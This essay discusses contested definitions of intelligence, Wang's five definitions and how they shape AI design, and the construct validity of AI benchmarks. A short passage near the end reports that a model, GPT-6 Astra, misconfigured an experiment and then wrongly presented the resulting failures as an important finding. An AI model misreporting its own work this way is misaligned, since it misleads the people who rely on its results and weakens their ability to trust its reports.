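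The survey relied on public information, and the researchers searched only in English. They also finished before OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, so their counts may not describe the companies that have taken up AGI since then.

### Disagreement about the word "intelligence"

A project that does state a technical goal often uses the word "intelligence" in it, and there is better evidence about how people define that word. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) contains 71 definitions: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopaedias and other collective sources, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Some of these would lead developers to build very different machines. The AI researcher Roger Schank wrote that intelligence "means getting better over time", and a poor chess program that improves a little each week meets that definition. An excellent program that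 never improves would do better under Minsky's definition, the "ability to solve hard problems". The psychologist Edwin Boring defined intelligence as whatever intelligence tests measure, so a developer who adopted his definition could set a goal simply by choosing a test.

Legg and Hutter thought that many of the definitions express "the same thing but in different words". They picked out three common features: an agent interacts with an environment, succeeds at some goal, and can adapt to different goals and environments. They combined these into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This is a fair summary of many of the definitions, especially those from AI researchers, but it omits distinctive parts of others, such as the limits on knowledge and resources in Wang's definition. A team that took those limits seriously would build a different system. A collection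 of definitions also can't show how many people hold each view.

Monett and Lewis (2018), in *Getting Clarity by Defining Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed people about definitions of intelligence. Only 58.6 per cent of 567 respondents agreed with the most widely accepted one. The respondents chose themselves and came from many professions, because the invitation, Lewis's *Research survey "Defining (machine) Intelligence"*, asked recipients to pass it on to any "homo sapiens" who might be interested. A follow-up paper, *Cognitive Biases Undermine Consensus on Definitions of Intelligence and Limit Understanding* (Monett, Hoge and Lewis, 2019), attributes some of the disagreement to cognitive biases.

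Researchers seem to agree more readily on what intelligence involves than on how to define it. Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, received 303 complete survey responses from researchers in fields including language processing, machine learning and neuroscience. More than 80 per cent chose generalisation, adaptability and reasoning as relevant to their use of the word "intelligence", and the choices hardly varied by field or seniority. Højer and colleagues acknowledged that respondents may not all have meant the same thing by "reasoning". Another 86 responses were incomplete, and many people dropped out after the background questions, just before they would have had to start saying what intelligence is. Højer and colleagues think this shows how hard the question is even for researchers who volunteer to answer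 it, though some may have quit simply because people often abandon online surveys.

People who work specifically on AGI have not agreed on the steps towards it. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* summarises the answers of 21 people who attended the 2009 AGI conference. They expected machines to surpass humans last, but showed little agreement on the order in which machines would pass a Turing test, do third-grade schoolwork and do Nobel-level science.

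These surveys show that the meaning of "intelligence" is contested, but they do not explain why a particular project would leave its goal unstated. Researchers in one laboratory can disagree with everyone else about the word and still know exactly what they are building. Fitzgerald and colleagues suggested interviewing people in the projects, which would be the most direct way to find out. Without such interviews, the evidence for each explanation is indirect.

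### The belief that definitions come late

Many researchers think defining intelligence can wait. According to Wang, who disagrees, they argue that many scientific concepts get good definitions only after research has matured, and that intelligence is too complex to define well now. They would rather pursue whatever looks fruitful in theory or practice, whether or not anyone calls it AI. McCarthy and Minsky both published versions of this view, which may be sensible if late definitions do no harm.

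The history of psychology gives less reason to expect that a definition will come as a field matures. Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining Intelligence*, call human intelligence one of psychology's oldest and most vigorously debated topics, and note that even agreeing on a definition has proven difficult. Alfred Binet, one of the psychologists in Legg and Hutter's collection, published on the subject in 1905, and more than a century of research since then has produced useful tests but no agreed definition.

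Someone who thinks it is too early to define intelligence can still say what a project should produce. McCarthy had no formal definition, but he still put a specific plan of work into the Dartmouth proposal. So the belief that a definition is premature may explain why a project leaves "intelligence" undefined in its goal, but not why it states no goal beyond that word.

### Tools and benchmarks

Researchers may also belong to a field because of the tools they use. Wang observes that other computer scientists usually identify AI by its techniques, which have changed over time. Many AI researchers feel closer to a subfield, such as vision or planning, than to AI as a whole, and they add or drop the "AI" label depending on its public image. Wang contrasts this with other sciences, where competing schools at least agree on which problems to study. Randall Davis, a president of the main American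 AI association, welcomed the variety in 1998 as a study of many possible intelligences. Ronald Brachman, another president, worried in 2006 that researchers were no longer putting the parts together.

The survey by Højer and colleagues supports this explanation. Respondents could choose several research goals, and only 16.2 per cent chose creating intelligent technology, compared with 72.5 per cent for adding to scientific knowledge and 58.1 per cent for creating useful technology. Højer and colleagues think 16.2 per cent may be too high, since people interested in intelligence were more likely to take part. Most respondents worked at universities, mainly in Europe and North America, so the figure may not apply to the large AI companies. But it suggests that many researchers in and around AI don't state the goal of creating an intelligent machine because they have other goals.

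This applies less well to projects that call themselves AGI projects, because the people in them chose the goal when they chose the name. Tools can still shape how they describe that goal. Hammer, for example, introduced his project as an attempt to combine the most valuable insights from five existing systems and his own earlier work, before describing the agent that should result.

Once a field has shared tools, its members can compete on a benchmark, which may take the place of a goal. Rohrer openly recommended something close to this for AGI. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens described the general process in 1998. When organisations use a common measure to allocate work and money, people begin to take it for granted, and it starts to shape what it measures. University rankings are one example. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) applies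 this argument to AGI and cites earlier work that found the same kind of lock-in around machine-learning benchmarks.

There is good reason to think that benchmarks take the place of stated goals, but it is uncertain whether they cause goals to go unstated. In a survey by Højer and colleagues, 62 per cent of respondents did not believe that any adequate test of intelligence exists, and only 37 per cent supported the most popular option, tests of generalisation. So researchers have not generally mistaken benchmark scores for intelligence. The lack of an agreed goal may be the reason they use benchmarks rather than a result of using them.

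### Funding and publicity

A broad label can attract money and attention that a narrow goal would not. The most suggestive evidence is the 39 projects that use the AGI label but have little visible AGI work, although it is a guess that they wanted publicity. Wang's remark that researchers add or drop the "AI" label as its public image changes also suggests that labels are chosen for their appeal. Neither piece of evidence shows that people avoid stating a goal in order to keep the label.

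Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, call the large companies' definitions of AGI "political instruments" that draw attention to certain abilities and help to justify existing business models. They also argue that the firms may gain from ambiguity when a contract depends on whether AGI has arrived. This is an inference from incentives, and a company with a reason to be vague may also be vague because its staff don't know the answer.

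Funders can instead push projects to state their goals, as DARPA does when it asks applicants what they are trying to do. In the 2020 survey, all nine projects with military connections, most of them through research funding, had stated a purpose, compared with 45 of the other 63. But nine projects are too few to support a firm conclusion, and most of them were at universities, where researchers usually state intellectual aims anyway. The effect of funding probably depends on the funder. An agency that reads proposals can demand a precise goal, while an investor excited by the name "AGI" may not ask for one.

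### Conflicting values

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue in *Unsocial Intelligence* that people cannot agree on what AGI is because they want different things from it. The paper treats intelligence as what philosophers call a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates, like "healthy". To call behaviour intelligent is partly to approve of it, so anyone who defines intelligence has to decide which behaviour is worth having. People who define AGI also have to decide which technology is worth building.

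The paper shows these choices in published definitions. A definition based on paid work, like OpenAI's, treats other work as less valuable. The coffee test requires a body, while a well-known framework from Google DeepMind leaves out physical tasks without explaining why. Legg and Hutter measure how well an agent achieves goals, whatever they are, so a machine that filled the world with paperclips could count as highly intelligent. Someone who thinks intelligence includes judging which goals are worth pursuing would disagree. In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig wrote that language models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. They acknowledged that these models were weak at arithmetic and at sticking to facts, so they were implicitly ranking those abilities below others, such as translation.

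Blili-Hamelin and colleagues show convincingly that the definitions contain such choices, but it is harder to show that values cause the disagreement. Two researchers might want the same machine but disagree about whether it could learn enough without a body, which is a question of fact. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty in a related case, and warn against using a definition to settle whether a machine needs human-like processes. In a survey by Højer and colleagues, only 23 per cent of respondents considered a body relevant to intelligence, compared with 86 per cent for generalisation. Researchers are therefore divided on one of the choices Blili-Hamelin and colleagues discuss, but the survey did not cover their reasons.

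Conflicting values also explain why the field has no common definition better than they explain why a single project leaves its goal unstated. A laboratory could choose a goal for its system, such as doing paid work or making coffee, and state it. Conflicting values would prevent this only if the people in the laboratory, or those it depends on, wanted different things.

### Holding a coalition together

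People who want different things may find it easier to work together under a vague name. Goertzel's account of the term AGI, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues quote, fits this explanation. In 2002 Goertzel and Pennachin emailed colleagues to ask for title suggestions for their book on approaches to powerful, broadly capable AI, and Shane Legg proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". The phrase began as a title for a collection of different approaches, and then became the name of a conference series and a field.

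The clearest documented case is the 2012 roadmap by Adams and colleagues, who openly left the order of abilities unsettled to avoid favouring one group. They also described their requirements for an AGI system as only "a convenient point of departure for discussion and collaboration". This is direct evidence that some AGI researchers accepted a less definite plan in order to keep a group together. But they were candid about their disagreements, so their case gives little reason to assume that other projects have hidden theirs for the same reason.

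Many researchers also recognize that their peers may not share their notion of intelligence. About 45 per cent of respondents to Højer and colleagues' survey thought most of their peers would share it, while 35 per cent were unsure and 20 per cent thought their view was in the minority. A vague term could help such a group work together even though some members know they may mean different things by it.

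If coalitions encourage vagueness, projects that need many allies should have vaguer aims than those with one founder. Hammer's project and AGI Brain each had a single founder and a fairly definite technical aim. Montréal AI, which wanted to create the largest AI community possible, had a much vaguer aim. Three projects picked for their contrast can't establish a pattern, but the 2020 survey records the size and partners of all 72 projects, which would allow a broader test.

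## How does the definition of intelligence change what gets built?

Two teams can both promise an intelligent machine and build machines that share almost no parts. Wang explains this by describing a person and a computer in the same notation and sorting definitions of intelligence by which parts of the two descriptions must match.

### Percepts, states and actions

Wang represents an agent over some period as a triple ⟨P, S, A⟩, where P = ⟨p₀, …, pₜ⟩ is the sequence of percepts it takes in, S = ⟨s₀, …, sₜ⟩ is the sequence of internal states it goes through, and A = ⟨a₀, …, aₜ⟩ is the sequence of actions it performs. For a translator, a percept might be a sentence on a page, an action might be typing its translation, and the states are whatever happens in the translator between the two.

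A working definition of intelligence then specifies how the computer's triple must resemble the human's. Wang finds five such definitions in use. In the table, plain letters stand for the human, letters with a prime (′) stand for the computer, and ≈ means "is similar to".

| Definition | Formula | Plain meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | P′ ≈ P, S′ ≈ S, A′ ≈ A | Similar input leads to similar internal changes and similar output |
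| Behaviour | P′ ≈ P, A′ ≈ A | Input and output match over the whole period, whatever happens inside |
| Capability | p′ᵢ ≈ pⱼ and a′ᵢ ≈ aⱼ, for some moments i and j | Given a problem that a person can solve, the computer produces a similar solution |
| Function | a′ᵢ = f′(p′ᵢ), aⱼ = f(pⱼ), f′ ≈ f | The computer has a similar rule for turning a problem into a solution |
| Principle | A′ = F′(P′), A = F(P), F′ ≈ F | The computer has a similar rule for turning its whole experience into behaviour |

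The descriptions of human intelligence become more general from top to bottom. To see how this affects a design, suppose a laboratory wants a machine that translates between Finnish and English. One of its test sentences is "Hän on lääkäri", which can mean "He is a doctor" or "She is a doctor" because Finnish uses one pronoun for both.

### Copying the brain or the behaviour

If the laboratory adopts the structure definition, its designers must include a model of a bilingual person's brain, detailed enough to compare with recordings from real brains. They may leave out a dictionary and ignore speed and cost. A machine that translated every sentence perfectly would still be a failure if its steps were unlike anything in a brain.

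Hierarchical Temporal Memory is a project of this kind. Its developers describe its central algorithm as a detailed and realistic model of a layer of cells in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer. Most artificial neural networks don't qualify, because their designers take inspiration from the brain without trying to match it.

Wang mainly objects that the structure definition is too closely tied to human beings. Flying and flying like a bird are both possible engineering goals, but an engineer who confused them would reject good aircraft for not flapping their wings. If copying the brain turned out to be the only way to get intelligence, Wang would call the work brain modelling and give up on AI as a separate concept.

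The behaviour definition lets the designers use any internal mechanism, but the machine must reproduce a human translator's pauses, slips and questions, such as asking the client whether the doctor is a man or a woman. The machine could get every sentence right and still fail because it was too fast or too consistent to pass for a person.

Turing's game is the best-known version of this standard. Wang also describes a milder version, in which researchers compare a program with psychological data. For example, researchers use ACT-R, a long-running computer model of human cognition, to model tasks such as remembering a list of words, then compare the output with people's results. Wang objects that human behaviour depends on biology, evolution and culture as well as intellect, so an intelligent alien would probably do badly at imitating a person.

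### Solving problems or reproducing functions

Under the capability definition, the laboratory chooses a set of texts and decides what counts as an acceptable translation. The designers can use any method that produces acceptable translations of those texts. They could store millions of finished translations and look up the right one, without including grammar, learning or any resemblance to a human translator. The machine fails if it gets too many of the texts wrong. Wang's examples of this approach are AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and IBM's question-answering system Watson.

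The capability formula requires only one match, so a phrasebook with a single correct entry would satisfy it. The definition therefore depends on which problems the laboratory lists, and Wang's main objection is that nobody has a good way to decide which problems require intelligence. Counting all problems would make AI just another name for computing, while counting only those that machines can't solve would remove each problem from the list as soon as somebody solved it.

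Stone had a different complaint, that this definition seems to stop at human performance even though game-playing programs had already surpassed it. Taken literally, the formula would penalise a machine for translating much better than any person. This is easy to fix by requiring a solution at least as good as the human one.

The phrasebook would fail under the function definition, because the designers need a rule that works for ordinary new sentences, not just the test sentences. They might divide translation into separate functions, such as analysing grammar, choosing between meanings of a word and composing English, and build each one. They can leave out the brain and the habits of any particular translator.

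Most AI textbooks follow this approach, with chapters on reasoning, learning, planning and so on. Soar, another long-running cognitive architecture (a design for the fixed parts of a mind), is meant to support the complete set of human cognitive functions. Wang's main objection is that researchers specify each function in isolation, under different assumptions, and then have trouble combining them.

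Isolating a function can also change it. Researchers commonly define machine learning as running an algorithm on data to produce a finished model, which then does the work. A human translator keeps learning while working, and one who discovers on page 40 that the doctor on page 3 is a woman will go back and correct the translation.

### Following a principle

The rule f applies to one problem at a time, while F applies to everything an agent has experienced. Designers who adopt the principle definition could therefore build a machine that starts with no Finnish. They must give it a general way to learn from experience and make decisions, so that it can learn Finnish from examples and corrections, and could have learned something else from different ones. Translating badly on the first day wouldn't count as failure, but repeating a mistake after a hundred clear corrections would.

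NARS, Wang's reasoning system, has built-in rules of inference but little built-in skill at any particular problem. If it gets the same task twice, it may reach a different answer the second time because its beliefs and priorities have changed. This could be a problem for a client who needs a legal term translated the same way throughout a contract. Wang accepts that NARS would be the wrong choice for an application that already has an efficient design.

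Critics have called the search for such principles "physics envy", because human intelligence seems too complicated and varied for a neat theory. Wang thinks most people will remain unconvinced until someone uses such a principle to build a system that others widely recognise as intelligent.

Wang himself defines intelligence by a general principle, so he has a stake in his comparison of the five kinds of definition. He objects that the other four are too closely tied to humans or too scattered, and a general principle avoids both objections almost automatically. A laboratory that had to deliver translations by next year would probably weigh these objections differently.

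### When a project mixes definitions

Engineers often face competing demands, such as speed and accuracy in machine translation, but a better algorithm can improve both. Competing definitions of intelligence are harder to reconcile, because the same result can count as a success under one and a failure under another.

Suppose human translators who see the Finnish sentence "Hän on lääkäri" without context write "He is a doctor" 70 times out of 100, although "hän" can mean either "he" or "she". Engineers following the behaviour definition have to reproduce this habit. Those following the capability definition see it as an error and want the machine to ask who the doctor is. A better algorithm would help each group get what it wants, but the laboratory would still have to choose which group to follow. The engineers could add a switch with two settings, but they would then have two translation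 systems and would need to decide which one to improve when time or money ran short.

Choosing a primary objective in advance gives researchers a way to decide when objectives conflict. Soar is a small example. In a description that Wang reproduces in an online introduction to AGI, Soar's developers called complete rationality, the use of all available knowledge for every task, "the ultimate in intelligence". They also wanted the full range of human cognitive functions, and for many years they tried to use as few mechanisms as possible. Up to version 8, Soar had only one learning mechanism. The developers moved to several when they tried to make sure the system could capture all the knowledge available while it was running. They had treated using few mechanisms as a secondary principle, so it was clear which principle to relax. The conflict was fairly mild, and redesign could deal with it.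 The example supports the advice to rank objectives, but not the stronger claim that mixed definitions are fatal to a project.

### The Strategic Computing program

Wang's practical evidence for that stronger claim is Strategic Computing, DARPA's machine-intelligence program of 1983 to 1993. Wang quotes a remark from Roland and Shiman's history of the program, *Strategic Computing* (2002), that "connecting the components is more crucial" than developing them, and adds that the difficulties were mainly theoretical. But Roland and Shiman make the remark about large technological systems in general, and many of the causes they describe for the program's difficulties have little to do with definitions of intelligence.

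DARPA pictured the program as a pyramid, with better chips and faster computers at the base. These would support AI software for vision, speech, language and expert reasoning, which would in turn support military applications and eventually machine intelligence. The plan depended heavily on a generic expert system, reusable software that could reason about many subjects once people supplied the knowledge. DARPA paid two companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, to develop one.

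Neither succeeded. Teknowledge's program, ABE, was supposed to combine knowledge-processing components regardless of which computers they ran on, but it arrived late and did less than the company had promised. Richard Fikes, who guided the work at IntelliCorp, left in October 1987. Roland and Shiman report that the remaining researchers each worked on their own part of the problem and nobody worked on connecting the parts. Losing the person in charge is an organisational problem that could have happened to a team with any definition of intelligence.

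The program's leaders also disagreed about its goals. Robert Kahn, who conceived the program, wanted to develop a broad base of technology and let applications grow out of it. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, wanted to start from specific military applications. *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI* (Salisbury, 2020) describes this tension as lasting throughout the program. It resembles the conflict Wang has in mind, since people working towards a general technology will make different design choices from people working towards a pilot's assistant. But Kahn and Cooper disagreed about how to organise research and what should drive it, which they could have done even if they shared a definition of intelligence.

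Jack Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, offered a diagnosis closer to Wang's. He argued that AI had yet to demonstrate "any unifying principles of self organization", and that expert systems owed their success to clever programming for narrow subjects. Salisbury gives the example of a vision system developed for autonomous navigation that could not be adapted for autonomous manufacturing. This is good evidence that the components lacked generality, but weaker evidence that their designers had incompatible ideas of intelligence, because a component can be too specialised even if everyone agrees on the goal.

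Some components did connect. Speech recognition and language understanding both exceeded their original targets and found military uses, and engineers used ABE to model and assemble the pilot's assistant. The program therefore shows that integration was hard and that AI lacked a shared theory, but it does not establish that rival definitions were the cause. Roland and Shiman never gained full access to DARPA's records, though they interviewed many participants. They found that even veterans of the program disagreed about its goals.

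### One goal or several?

Many researchers expect the different approaches to converge eventually. Wang describes two common ways of expressing this. The saying "all roads lead to Rome" implies that the approaches are different routes to one goal. The parable of the blind men who each touch part of an elephant suggests that researchers should combine their partial answers.

Wang prefers an analogy from Su Shi's poem about Mount Lu, which looks like a range from one direction and a cliff from another. Both are views of the whole mountain, so joining them would not produce the mountain. Wang argues that each definition of intelligence similarly generalises from human intelligence as a whole, and that systems built on different definitions can be very different. Wang concludes that these systems belong to separate research fields, which partly overlap and share the name "AI" for historical reasons.

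The formulas support a weaker conclusion, that complete success under one definition can bring success under another. The behaviour formula is the structure formula without the internal states, so a machine that fully satisfied the structure definition would also satisfy the behaviour definition. A machine whose whole sequence of actions matched a person's would also match that person's solutions to particular problems, which is what the capability definition requires. And a machine with the human rule F and a human's experience should behave much like a human.

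Wang's claim is stronger for unfinished work. A model of half a brain may translate no Finnish, while a large phrasebook translates some Finnish without bringing anyone closer to a model of the brain. Wang also points out that a simulated brain would not necessarily behave like a person, because human behaviour also depends on a body and a lifetime of experience. Satisfying the structure formula would require simulating those as well. Experiments would then have to show whether progress towards one goal helps with another, and the answer may differ between pairs of goals. Wang allows for this by saying that the definitions "often (though not always)" require different design decisions.

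People can also combine definitions deliberately. In *Defining Artificial Intelligence: a reply to Wang*, Crosby and Shevlin suggest giving success at tasks a slightly larger role in Wang's definition, which would bring it closer to how people use the word "intelligence" for animals and human experts. The translation laboratory could follow their suggestion by requiring a machine that learns languages from experience and becomes good at them. The two requirements would conflict only if some feature helped with one and harmed the other.

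*What Should AGI Learn From AI & CogSci?*, by Wang, Steunebrink and Thórisson, distinguishes general intelligence from its human and computer forms, and proposes that designers copy a human feature only if there is a reason for every intelligent system to have it. A translator's ability to use context would probably pass this test, and a translator's tiredness probably wouldn't. But the test assumes that there is a general kind of intelligence for a theory to describe. A researcher modelling the brain might want to copy the tiredness, and one who only wanted good translations might not care about the theory.

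The definition also affects how far a machine could surpass people. Under the capability definition, Wang thinks it possible or even inevitable that machines will become more intelligent than humans, because the set of problems machines can solve keeps growing while the set humans can solve stays roughly the same. Under the principle definition, Wang rules out an incomprehensible superintelligence, because the machine would still follow principles its builders understood. This second argument is doubtful, since a person can understand every rule of chess and still not know why a strong program made a particular move.

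### Large language models

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are a more serious challenge to Wang's separation. Their developers begin by training a model to predict text, most of it written by people. This goal is close to the behaviour definition, restricted to written language. The resulting models can also translate, write programs and answer exam questions, although nobody built a separate component for each task. OpenAI described GPT-4, released in 2023, as performing at human level on various professional and academic benchmarks.

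One training method has therefore produced systems that do well on behaviour and capability and perform many of the tasks researchers once assigned to separate functions. This is probably because human writing contains the results of human abilities. To predict the English version of a Finnish contract accurately, for example, a model has to do much of what a translator does. In this case, work on one goal helped with others, which counts against any general rule that the best way to reach one goal is a poor way to reach the rest.

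Wang's online introduction, last updated in February 2026, lists ChatGPT under the behaviour goal. It also classifies ChatGPT's technical approach as "unified", meaning that developers start with a single core technique and extend it. Wang acknowledges that large language models have "astonishing capability in many domains", but still holds that the five objectives "do not subsume each other". Wang says that people who see these models as the right path to AGI usually take the term to mean a system that can solve every problem humans can solve. Wang calls this definition intuitive and widely accepted, though critics find it too focused on humans and their behaviour. Wang thinks it underlies many of the current debates about the models.

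Wang also warns that people often say a system has an ability after seeing it succeed once, without showing that it succeeds in most or all cases. One match is also enough to satisfy the capability formula. The warning is more useful for a surprising new ability than for everyday translation, where people have tried language models on a huge variety of sentences.

Placing ChatGPT under behaviour is debatable. It fits the way developers first train the model, but the OpenAI description that Wang reproduces emphasises benchmark performance, which is a standard of capability. Developers then train their models to give helpful and correct answers, even where a typical person would give a worse one. At this stage, the goals of imitating people and performing well diverge, as Wang would expect. For example, translating a contract in four seconds makes a chatbot a better product but a less convincing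 imitation of a human translator. Even so, developers arrived at the better product by first training the model to imitate people.

Success on the other two definitions is less clear. Developers of language models don't generally try to match the internal states of a brain, so good translations are little evidence of success under the structure definition. As for the principle definition, Wang wrote in 2019 that deep learning had trouble learning in real time from data that arrives piece by piece. A current chatbot can use a correction from earlier in the same conversation. If a client explains that the Finnish doctor is a woman, for example, the chatbot can write "she" for the rest of the contract. Some products also save notes for later conversations, but developers usually keep the model's internal parameters fixed while people use it. Whether the chatbot has learned from experience in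 the sense F requires depends partly on whether the saved notes count as part of the agent.

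## How does an unclear definition weaken tests and forecasts?

A project that leaves "intelligence" undefined still has to test its machine, and the test then takes the place of a definition. Rohrer hoped a benchmark would openly serve as the definition for AGI research. Usually a test becomes the definition more gradually, in four steps.

Researchers start by naming something they want a machine to have, such as reasoning, without saying what would count as having it. They then choose tasks that are easy to collect and that a computer can mark, and use these to stand in for the concept. Developers work to raise their scores, keeping the changes that help on those tasks and dropping the others. Someone then reports the higher scores as an improvement in reasoning. Critics have little basis for disputing this, because nobody defined reasoning at the start.

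*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) discusses GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school mathematics word problems. A program marks an answer correct if it exactly matches the stored one. The benchmark's creators said the problems were useful for probing the "informal reasoning ability" of large language models. Scores rose over the years, but models did much worse when other researchers tested them on a new set of similar questions. The training data for some models had probably included the original problems or close variants of them.

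When many teams try to beat the same benchmark, the techniques that survive are the ones that suit it, even if every developer is honest. Bean and colleagues still consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics. They are less comfortable with treating a score as evidence of "logical reasoning", because the benchmark's creators said that reading comprehension was part of the difficulty.

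### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the concept it is meant to measure. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1950s for properties, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly.

The imaginary laboratory that wanted a program to learn unfamiliar board games can show how a test fails. Suppose 45 of the 60 games in its benchmark are relatives of chess or draughts, because those were the easiest to find. Program A has a powerful chess-style search built in. Program B lacks this search and learns each game from its rules. After testing both on the benchmark, the laboratory asks outsiders to invent 30 games nothing like chess or draughts.

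| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Wins in the 45 games related to chess or draughts | 44 | 30 |
| Wins in the 15 other benchmark games | 4 | 10 |
| Benchmark score, out of 60 | 48 (80%) | 40 (67%) |
| Wins in the 30 newly invented games | 8 (27%) | 20 (67%) |

Program A leads by 13 percentage points on the benchmark but trails by 40 on the new games. These results are correct and repeatable. The mistake is to call the benchmark score a measure of how well a program learns unfamiliar games.

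Researchers can catch such a mistake in several ways. They can check whether the tasks cover all the important parts of the concept (content validity), which would have exposed the surplus of chess-like games. They can check whether scores predict later performance (predictive validity), as the laboratory did with the invented games. They can also check that scores agree with those from a different test of learning, such as how quickly each program picks up a card game, and don't closely follow anything unrelated to learning. If program A's score halved on a slower computer while program B's barely changed, the laboratory would have reason to think that its benchmark partly measures search speed.

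All these checks require a definition. If the laboratory had promised only "intelligence", a supporter of program A could reply that intelligence means searching well and the 30 invented games are the unfair test. Nobody could refute this with more testing, because the disagreement is about what the tests should measure.

A test is also less informative when it is unclear which system is being tested. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments, under the standard set-up, and 99.9 per cent under one that kept the model's reasoning between requests. Interpreting these scores requires deciding whether the stored reasoning is part of the model.

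### How often benchmarks define what they measure

Before language models became famous, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) had already observed in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that AI researchers prize a few influential benchmarks and treat record scores on them as progress towards flexible, general systems. They argued that these benchmarks lack construct validity as "general" measures. Their position paper covers prominent benchmarks, so it doesn't show how common the problem is across the field.

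Bean and colleagues reviewed benchmarks for language models, starting with 46,114 papers that six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing published between 2018 and 2024. Keyword searches reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out the clearly irrelevant ones. A team of 29 experts then examined the remaining papers by hand and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each paper, a reviewer recorded what the benchmark was supposed to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored them and what its creators claimed.

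Of the papers, 78.2 per cent defined what they were measuring. The reviewers judged 47.8 per cent of these definitions to be contested, meaning that the concept, such as "harmlessness", has many possible definitions or no clear one. About 182 of the 445 benchmarks (41 per cent) therefore used a widely agreed definition, about 166 used a contested one, and about 97 gave none.

A contested definition is much better than no definition. People will never fully agree on what makes a chatbot harmless, but if a researcher states one meaning, readers can see what a harmlessness score covers. Bean and colleagues suggest that when researchers disagree on a definition, they can at least say what the concept excludes, for example that repeating a memorised answer is not reasoning. Someone who reads only the headline score may still assume a different definition.

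The review also found weaknesses in the later steps. About 12 per cent of the benchmarks took all their tasks from readily available data, which can introduce unintended bias. AIME, for instance, is a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators, so its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model could do well on it and still make mistakes with larger numbers. Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

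Only 53.4 per cent of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and only 16 per cent used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates when comparing models. On a 100-question test, a model that scores 84 is not clearly better than one that scores 80, because the choice of questions could easily produce a gap of that size.

These percentages depend on the reviewers' judgement. Two people independently reviewed a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, so another team might well classify some definitions differently. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without submitting them to a conference, including some that feature in product announcements. It documents how often definitions are missing or disputed, but did not test whether benchmarks with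 clear definitions predict performance better than the others.

Some newer evidence comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress and has begun to grade other people's benchmarks. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* that the group had verified one benchmark and found three flawed. It could not reach a verdict on four others because too little information about them had been published. Eight benchmarks are too few to generalise from.

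### Similar scores and different work

Any one benchmark covers only a narrow set of tasks, so Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many of them into a single scale on which people can compare models over time. However, two models can reach the same score in different ways. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reported an overall score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On the software benchmarks alone, GPT-6 Astra scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. Which model is "more capable" therefore depends on whether the term refers to math or software engineering.

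Epoch AI could also check directly how its index related to useful work, by giving models tasks that its own staff do. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on such tasks in November 2026. People graded the results by hand against the standard they would apply to an employee. Two newer models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were roughly tied at the top of the index, and Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. But GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent on Epoch's tasks, 17 points below Fable 5.2. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, although two of Anthropic's reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

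*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), which covers an earlier round of the study, explains what these percentages mean. Each piece of work, such as a graphic or a research plan, was graded against a list of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. A score of 65 per cent means that the work met 65 per cent of the requirements, and every piece of work at that level would have gone back for revision. It does not mean that AI could do 65 per cent of the job, or that it is 65 per cent of the way to automating it, since the models may have met the easier requirements first.

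Because these requirements are missing, a grader could give a system credit for work that reaches a wrong conclusion. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but allowed them too little text to work with, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then wrongly presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A grader could still give it credit for running the experiment and writing up the results.

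In that earlier round, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 both averaged 65 per cent. Their index scores were close too, so in October the index predicted the result on Epoch's tasks fairly well. A month later, two successors with similar index scores were 17 points apart. The October round had only 11 tasks, all from one small research organisation, so a different employer might find a smaller gap, or one in the other direction. Still, the November result shows that models with similar index scores can perform differently at work.

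The index may still be a good test. It combines benchmark results, and nothing in Hong's study suggests that it does so incorrectly. It would lack construct validity only if someone used it to claim that the two models were equally good at jobs like those at Epoch. Hong and colleagues give three reasons why such a claim can be wrong. Benchmark developers often set the difficulty to separate new models from old ones, rather than models from people. They also prefer tasks that are easy to grade. Finally, companies sometimes train models for a benchmark, as schools prepare students for the SAT.

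Testing models on real work removes some of these problems, but someone still has to choose the work. The research firm SemiAnalysis released a benchmark called GDPx in November 2026, with 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and quantitative trading. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, although they thought it was poor at software engineering. Fable 5.2 had come out well ahead of Astra on Epoch's tasks.

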